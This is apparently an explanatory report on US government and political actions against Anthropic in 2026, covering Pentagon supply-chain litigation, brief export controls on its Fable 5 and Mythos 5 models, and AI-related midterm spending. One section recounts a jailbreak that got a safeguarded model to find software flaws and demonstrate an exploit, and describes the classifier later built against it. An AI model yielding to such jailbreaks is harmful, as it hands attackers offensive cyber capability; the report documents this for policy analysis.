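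Lin also found little support for the security case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that a model does not change once it is on the Pentagon's systems and that the company can't reach it there. Each new version needs the Pentagon's testing and approval. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March, but a week later he discussed only the risk of tampering in future updates. By the summer, government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the remaining objection was that officials did not trust Anthropic.

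She also found the procedure faulty. Regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael, its own negotiator. Officials told Congress that no milder measure would work, but they did not discuss any. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the commercial ban.

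Lin held that the three measures were unlawful retaliation and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action.

Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticised Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He granted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good argument for replacing Claude, which Lin allowed, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator and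 the personnel office also had to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was more deferential from the start. On 8 April three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military gets AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court described the cause in much the same way in September. Todd Blanche,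 the acting attorney general, called the April order "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

At the 19 May hearing, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, in an opinion by Katsas.

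The majority began with the text of the 2018 act, which covers "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The act also covers a person who may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. It wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", a passage that Anthropic's lawyers later quoted and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reproduced. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is controlling what the model will do, however good its intentions, and the Pentagon may treat the refusal as a risk if it could hamper an operation.

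The majority's reading avoids the weakness that defeated the government's case before Lin. It does not matter that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has it, because the training has already happened. The record contains one example of the kind of failure the majority had in mind. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some prompts. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice, which the majority's reading does not require.

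The Pentagon had also failed to give Anthropic the advance notice the 2018 act requires. The majority called this harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had refused to make that assumption about the other designation, because a secretary with better information might have decided differently.

The majority focused on causation in addressing the retaliation claim. According to Mondaq, it found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, which had no connection to the company's public advocacy on AI safety. If so, it does not matter how much protection the speech deserved or how frightening the penalty was.

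Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a supply chain risk, but that was the majority's position, so the sentence is almost certainly missing a "not". A disagreement over the definition would concern the statute's reach and would not by itself support the claim that the Pentagon was punishing speech.

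### Where the courts disagree

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because each court had different penalties before it.

| Measure | What it barred | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Lin: unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's commercial ban, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin: unlawful retaliation, with no legal authority |
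| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Lin: unlawful retaliation, and outside the statute |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Anthropic's products in Pentagon contracts | D.C. Circuit: lawful, 2 to 1 |

The appeals court did not rule on Trump's order or the commercial ban, the two measures that a dispute over military terms explains least well. An agency that uses Claude to summarise documents, for example, has no stake in autonomous weapons. The section 4713 designation is closer to an ordinary refusal to buy, and a refused contract term more plausibly caused it.

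Still, the department made both designations on the same day and from the same facts, so it is hard to see how only one could be punishment. The courts seem to have asked different questions about speech. Lin considered Anthropic's public statements about the negotiation, while the majority, on Mondaq's account, looked for a link to its advocacy on AI safety. A company could be penalized for publicizing a contract dispute rather than for its views on AI in general. Anthropic does not accept this distinction and, in its request for a rehearing, describes the same events as retaliation for "speech about AI safety".

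The evidence doesn't settle what the Pentagon would have done to a company that refused the term quietly, because the court records describe no such company. Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that he would have carried out his threat even without the publicity. Michael's memo and his email of 4 March suggest that the publicity was decisive. Most plausibly, the Pentagon would not have imposed the penalties without the refusal, and the public argument made them harsher. That would be enough for Anthropic to win on the broad measures, because the government has to justify everything it did, but perhaps not on the narrow one.

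Mondaq warns contractors that, under the majority's reading, ordinary model training, safety guardrails and contractual limits on use can now qualify as manipulation. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so Hegseth could in principle designate any of them. That doesn't explain why he designated only one. The majority's explanation is that the company refused a contract term, which Hegseth said no other supplier had objected to. But the threat of designation gives the other suppliers a reason not to object.

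Anthropic made a version of this argument on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's lawyers wrote that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A Trump-aligned think tank opposed the request with a brief that cites Anthropic's own warnings about frontier models. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that the government told the court on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court.

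The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive. The government's appeal in California against Lin's provisional order is on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit finishes.

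### Which trigger

Of the four triggers, contract terms are the best-supported explanation for the exclusion. Anthropic's refusal led to the deadline, Hegseth named it as the reason beforehand, and the appeals court accepted it as the cause. Anthropic had already warned about catastrophic risk for years, including while the Pentagon cleared it for secret work and offered it $200 million. OpenAI, whose chief executive signed the same statement on extinction as Amodei, announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban.

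Warnings played a part if the word covers everything Amodei said in public, but the speech that Lin protected was mostly about military use. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because today's models make mistakes, which is an ordinary argument about a faulty product, though one with lethal consequences. He did not argue in the negotiations that Claude might escape human control. His fear of surveillance comes closer to catastrophic risk, because the January essay connected it with "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The government included that essay, which also covers other dangers, in its official record of the decision, but Michael's stated complaint was about publicity during a negotiation.

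The evidence that partisan ties led to the exclusion is mostly officials' language. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Lin treated such phrases as signs that officials were punishing a viewpoint. The parts of Michael's memo that she quotes do not mention party, donations, the hiring of Biden officials or lobbying. Amodei, however, told his staff that Anthropic's support for AI regulation was one reason for its treatment. Partisan ties or lobbying could have made officials more willing to think badly of the company, but neither court found that they caused the penalties.

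The case is therefore weak evidence that a company is penalized for warning about extinction, and better evidence that it is penalized for refusing the Pentagon and then explaining the refusal in public. A company that takes catastrophic risk seriously is more likely to end up in that position because it is more likely to have limits it will not drop.

### What it cost

The July 2025 agreement was Anthropic's most visible loss, but a small one. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, the agreement would have brought in $100 million a year, about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025. It is unclear how much of the agreement the company has lost. The Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers told Lin that federal agencies had not yet terminated them.

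Civilian agencies acted quickly. GSA suspended Claude on the government's shared AI service the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. The State Department told staff in a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security followed, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. These measures continued unhindered for only four weeks, until Lin's injunction of 26 March.

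Anthropic expected to lose much more through its customers. More than a hundred businesses told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival's model on work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin that, if the measures stood, it would lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". These are the plaintiff's own estimates, but the government offered no alternative figures.

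Government lawyers replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, and it had, from an annualized $7 billion in October 2025 to a reported $65 billion in August 2026. Lin gave this little weight because most of the growth they cited came after she had suspended the measures. She was right that the growth isn't evidence of what the boycott would have done. A lasting ban on dealings with every military contractor might have cut Anthropic off from much of corporate America, including the cloud companies it relies on.

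Anthropic's revenue growth is better evidence about the section 4713 designation, which no court suspended after Hegseth made it in March and which was in force while revenue grew. This suggests the company can easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Even a loss of $5 billion would be less than 8 per cent of its August revenue rate. The appeals court's remark in April about a contained financial risk looks accurate for the one penalty it was judging.

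Contractors bear some of the burden instead. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon asked some of them to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and it set a 30 September deadline for ending all its dealings with the company. According to Mondaq, the duty applies contract by contract, once a contracting officer gives written direction. A contractor may still use Claude in its commercial or back-office work, but it must be able to document the separation. Several technology trade associations told Lin that members were re-engineering products they sold to the government, and feared that officials could do the same to them without findings or process. In a separate brief, 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

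Rivals gained the business that Anthropic lost, though the court records don't show how much it was worth. OpenAI had its Pentagon agreement, and whichever company replaced Claude at the Food and Drug Administration's contractor gained a customer. The government did not stop using Anthropic's models entirely. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in two courts, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, according to news reports.

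## Warnings used as grounds to restrict or discredit the company

By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was giving its most specific warning yet, about its own Mythos models. It said repeatedly that they had superhuman hacking skills and were too dangerous to release to the public. Opponents who believe such a warning can cite it as a reason to restrict the product, and the company must then argue that the product is safer than it sounded. Those who don't believe it can accuse the company of exaggerating and use the warning as proof.

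In July 2026, the Washington Examiner published two criticisms of Anthropic's warnings about its own AI. On July 1, Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported a specialist's view that the dire warnings were "pure hype". On July 17, an opinion piece, *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026), accused the company of "begging" for government intervention and cited that summer's export controls as evidence of the harm. Both criticisms could be right if officials acted on an inflated claim.

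### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while anyone could use Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to help find software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's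 response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those made by Anthropic's rivals.

The next day officials told Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a deadline of 90 minutes. In a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 that afternoon, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required the company to get a licence before giving anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, access to either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had switched off both models for everyone.

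Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

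The department had never used these powers in this way. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

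Mayer Brown was more favorable to the government on one point. It wrote that the models' reported offensive abilities gave a factual basis in the public record for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence, and Anthropic had supplied much of that record.

### Two accounts of the order

The next day, after talking to people inside and outside government, Sacks gave the administration's side in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. He wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly", after Amodei refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. He argued that Fable was Mythos behind guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, users could reach Mythos, which Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. He thought it was hard to call a way into a cyberweapon anything but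 serious. He added that the company's reaction was "very much at odds with their branding and ethos" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

On this account, Amodei and his colleagues had taught officials how dangerous the model was, and could hardly complain when officials believed them.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. At launch, it had said that no developer could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. It argued that the government's standard would stop all new releases if applied to every company.

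This is a good answer about the jailbreak that Amazon found, but it only partly answers Sacks. A jailbreak matters more when the model is more dangerous, and Anthropic itself described Mythos as more dangerous than GPT-5.5. Anthropic replies that a narrow jailbreak doesn't unlock the rest of the model's abilities, and that thousands of hours of testing by governments and outside groups had found no jailbreak that did. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Still, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) noted that at least one security researcher who saw Amazon's work regarded it as defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak".

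The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei cooperated. A source close to the company said its officials had met with the administration by video every day since the first contact, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and both reports can be true. A developer can hardly train and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so the practical choice that Friday was to withdraw the model or refuse.

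It is harder to say how much Anthropic's warnings influenced the order, because officials had other reasons to worry. The National Security Agency had been using Mythos since April and could judge the model's capabilities without relying on Amodei. The Washington Post reported that the agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. After the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor's source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

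The best evidence that Anthropic's reputation mattered is that other models could do the same things and their makers received no such letter. But Mythos was the more capable underlying model, which is a legitimate reason to treat it differently. At the government's request, another developer released its new models on 26 June only to a small group of partners. That was a milder measure than a letter threatening prosecution, but it suggests that warnings and old quarrels were not the only reasons for the letter.

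### What ended the controls

Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on 26 June, writing that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been unavailable for a little over 18 days, longer than the two weeks given in the headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

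Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, an automated filter, that the company trained for the reopening. It blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported and passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. Anthropic wrote that the Commerce Department's own AI testers had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own experts considered strong.

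Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models so officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It offered staff and computing power for this work. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the technique. According to Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. Anthropic is the scale's main author and would benefit from that result, so others have reason to check the scale.

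In its 12 June statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Critics called it inconsistent to ask for this power and then object to its use, but a company can support the power and still object to an order that arrives without written evidence and takes effect the same evening.

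The administration was also inconsistent. Its AI Action Plan called for spreading American AI worldwide, and Brookings (2026) wrote that it had "set fire to its own strategy" by cutting foreigners off from an American model. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary cooperation with developers. That August, Sacks mocked approval before release as "a DMV for AI", although the government had recently required a licence for Fable.

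### The think tank's brief

Anthropic's more general warnings came up in the court case over the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. Foretek (2026) reported on 10 November that a Trump-aligned think tank had urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world.

In April, when the case was before three judges, the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. Another group may have written the November brief, but the institute's argument shows how such statements can help the Pentagon. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O’Neill, 2026), the institute's chief legal officer says that a company cannot build "world-changing technology", sell it to the military, and then decide when the country may use it in its own defence. She complains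 that Anthropic wants to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it". The more a company insists that its technology could change or endanger the world, the stranger it seems for that company to set the limits on its use.

The power of a technology doesn't show that its supplier is a risk. The 2018 act the Pentagon used is about sabotage and manipulation, and Anthropic's warnings are not evidence that it would do either. They may even support the contract terms it refused to give up. If frontier models are as unpredictable as Anthropic says, it makes more sense to require a human decision before one kills somebody. Amodei had already conceded that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and Anthropic had offered to help it change suppliers, which would have left the government free to fight without Claude.

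The brief is also in tension with the government's filing eight days later, in which it played down the case's legal importance. A case about who controls a technology that threatens the world seems important enough for every judge on the court to hear. The government can answer that a case about an important technology does not necessarily raise an important legal question.

Courts would not treat the brief as retaliation, because a private group wrote it and anyone may quote a company's public statements. The government may also use speech as evidence. In a 1993 hate-crime case, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows courts to use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. A company therefore has a strong complaint if officials punish it for issuing a warning, but a much weaker one if they act on a danger and cite the warning as evidence of it. In practice, it can be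 hard to tell which of these officials are doing.

### If AI is like a nuclear weapon

In January 2026 Amodei said that letting China buy advanced American chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The journalist Derek Thompson quoted this to Clark in an interview that March. Thompson (2026) pointed out in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* that American law doesn't allow private companies to build nuclear weapons, and asked why they should be allowed to build AI for profit. Sacks similarly complained in June that Anthropic compares AI to nuclear weapons and races ahead anyway.

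Both obvious answers to the question create problems for Anthropic. If it says the comparison was loose, critics will ask which of its other warnings were loose. Standing by the comparison seems to imply that the government should take over frontier AI, including Anthropic's. Thompson observed that the analogy appears in arguments for export controls, government attention and international cooperation, but not in arguments about who should own the technology.

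Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, micro scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide which products may leave it. He said that government should keep some things to itself, and that a company's job is to find the dangerous abilities and work with officials to remove them from what it sells. He gave the example of Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which tested how much Claude understood about nuclear technology and helped the company avoid spreading that knowledge.

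This explains why the government should not treat every use of AI like a bomb. Using an assistant to draft spreadsheets should not require a security clearance. It is less convincing as a defence of private ownership, because a government that found a private factory able to make nuclear weapons would not let the owner decide what it produced. The Fable episode also exposed a practical weakness. Fable was an attempt to sell the useful abilities and hold back the dangerous ones, as Clark described, but Anthropic concedes that nobody can yet separate them perfectly.

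Clark's reply also deals only with misuse. In his October essay, he feared a system that pursues goals its makers never intended. A developer can't remove that danger by choosing which products to sell, because it would arise inside the company building the system.

Nuclear power is a better comparison for Amodei than the factory. Private companies own and run reactors in the United States under licences from a federal commission that can shut them down. His FAA-style proposal of June is close to this. But answering Thompson this way means conceding that private companies should not build such systems under the current terms, while Anthropic continues to build them.

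Anthropic's older reply is that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better for cautious companies to lead than careless ones. A leading company can show that safeguards are practical, and governments are more likely to listen to it. Anthropic has some evidence for its caution. It held Mythos back from general release, doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch, and accepted that the filters would annoy paying customers.

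This reply is weak because any developer can consider itself more careful than its rivals and say the same. It also assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't speed up the race, which is hard to check. A new competitor with excellent models gives the others a reason to hurry, and, as Liron Shapira argued during the October 2025 dispute, a safety-minded company can make the whole industry look respectable. Above all, the cautious company has to behave differently when caution hurts its interests. Sacks presented Amodei's refusal to withdraw Fable as a failure to do so. Anthropic can fairly say that it refused because of a technical judgment that its later tests supported, but a careless company would make the same claim.

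None of this affects whether the warnings are true, since a company that should not be building dangerous AI may still be right about the danger. The consistency argument is therefore better as a criticism of Anthropic's conduct than as a reason to ignore its warnings.

### The price of a frank disclosure

Thompson also asked why a company would talk like this. Henry Ford never said that if the Model T succeeded, hundreds of thousands of Americans would die in car accidents every decade, though it would have been accurate. Clark answered that the technology industry had lost a great deal of trust by predicting only good things, and that people need to know what is coming so they can prepare. This is a respectable reason to be frank, but it builds trust slowly and some of that trust goes to the whole industry, while the company that speaks takes the political damage alone.

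Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One publishes that its model can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. The other writes that its model has improved at security tasks and that it has taken appropriate precautions. If someone gets past the safeguards of both, officials can quote the first company's description to justify an emergency order. If that company replies that the problem is minor, critics can accuse it of having exaggerated before or of hiding something now. The second company can call the same problem minor without contradicting itself, so a careful lawyer would recommend its wording.

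Some factors weaken the incentive to stay silent. Anthropic's description of Mythos was also good publicity, and foreign governments and businesses clamoured for access after the announcement. SB 53 keeps the largest developers from staying silent, although they choose the wording. The export controls did not stop Anthropic from going public that autumn either. But Anthropic was already one of the most valuable private companies in the world when Lutnick's letter arrived, and a smaller developer might not survive 18 days without its main product. Unless officials run their own tests on every leading model, a developer's description of its own model will be the easiest evidence for them to find, and the vaguest description will be the safest to publish.

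## Campaign money and federal action against state AI laws

In August 2025, technology investors launched a campaign fund to keep politicians who write AI safety laws out of Congress, and in December Trump ordered his officials to challenge the state laws. Both moves threatened the part of Anthropic's lobbying that had worked, since states were passing rules that Congress would not.

### Leading the Future

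Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. At its launch, its backers promised $100 million for AI-friendly candidates in both parties. Fortune (2025) noted that its position matched Sacks's.

Leading the Future has received money more slowly than it has announced it. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows receipts of $50.3 million by the end of 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave another $25 million in the first quarter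 of 2026, by which time the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White, puts the network's actual receipts at $80.8 million. Four people, the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz, account for about 93 per cent of that.

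The network is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, runs advertisements about legislation. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the investors were responding to Anthropic's work on state laws. Without that work, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." If he is right, lobbying provoked the spending, and warnings contributed only by leading to bills.

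In October 2025 a White House official told NBC News that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing, and that donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, had worked for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Officials complained that nobody had consulted them and that the money might help Democrats win seats. They did not object to the group's policy, which was close to Trump's own. The episode is good evidence that partisan ties could draw a threat from the White House even against people who were not warning about AI, because these donors were paying to defeat the people who issued the warnings.

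Trump's allies had a fund of their own in mind. Fox News described Innovation Council Action, which had built a scorecard ranking lawmakers by their support for the president's AI agenda and planned to spend $100 million. It had stayed out of the primaries as late as June 2026, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*

### Anthropic's $40 million

A rival network, Public First, formed a few months after Leading the Future. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In explaining the first gift, Anthropic (2026) cited two risks it also raised in its warnings, that people would use AI to make dangerous weapons and that AI systems would act outside their users' control.

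Anthropic wrote in July that Public First Action may not use either gift to influence an election. The condition is weaker than it seems because the nonprofit also funds super PACs, and Anthropic's money can cover its policy work while other donors pay for the campaign advertisements. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei himself gave the network $1 million.

Anthropic announced the first gift fifteen days before Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. The contract dispute had its own deadline, so the timing is weak evidence that the two were connected.

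Anthropic could afford all this. Its two gifts come to about 0.06 per cent of its annualized revenue in August 2026. It also spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier and about 50 per cent more than OpenAI, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). That NPR report discloses that Anthropic financially supports NPR. A state legislator running for office has much more to fear from a hostile fund than Anthropic does.

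### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The seat is so safely Democratic that the primary decides who holds it. Leading the Future made him its first target in November, when he was far from the lead in a crowded field. The network spent $8.2 million opposing Bores, virtually all the money it spent against any candidate this election cycle.

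Think Big's first advertisement, in December, argued that measures like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". It did not discuss whether AI is dangerous. The next one, in January, turned from AI law to Bores's past work at Palantir. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), it said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars there from "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores denied that he had worked on the ICE contract and sent a cease-and-desist letter. The attack was awkward for its sponsors because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, had given money to the network's Republican affiliate.

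Vlasto raised AI risk with the press, accusing Bores of wanting to please his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". The claim about Bores's supporters had some basis. City & State found that almost half the money Bores had raised by early 2026 came from California addresses, and that Berkeley, a centre of the AI safety movement, had given slightly more than Manhattan. But Democratic voters in Manhattan were more likely to care about deportations than about AI doomers, and the advertisements reflected that.

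The network did much the same in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but never mentioned AI. The sponsors presumably did not think their views on AI were popular.

In March each side showed Transformer a poll suggesting that its own advertisements were working. By early June the AI groups had spent $9.7 million on the race, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and the total reached about $27 million by the vote on 23 June. Groups supporting Bores spent $19 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. About $15 million of that came from Public First's network, $3.3 million from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and the rest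 from smaller groups.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent, helped by $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the endorsement of the retiring congressman. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on new data centres. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not take direction from either of them.

Leading the Future did not keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of Congress, but it may have had another goal. Kovacevich thinks such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Bores said his opponents wanted to make people afraid to stand up to them. A legislator who watched him lose might well decide that sponsoring the next safety bill was not worth the trouble, even though nobody can show that the advertisements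 caused his defeat.

There is also evidence that the attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an ally of Bores, but Weigel (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, 2025) had seen the same effect seven months earlier. The $19 million spent in his favour makes it impossible to say how much of his rise came from the backlash.

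Leading the Future also lost donor support after the race. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and in October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report.

### November 2026

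Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported. Both AI networks claimed successes.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the cycle | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, soon after the vote | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
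| Spending on Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future spent mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Sledge calculated just before the election that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The six contested races below are more informative. The figures come from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

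| Race | AI network's spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's allies: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), in the primary | Moskowitz |
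| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
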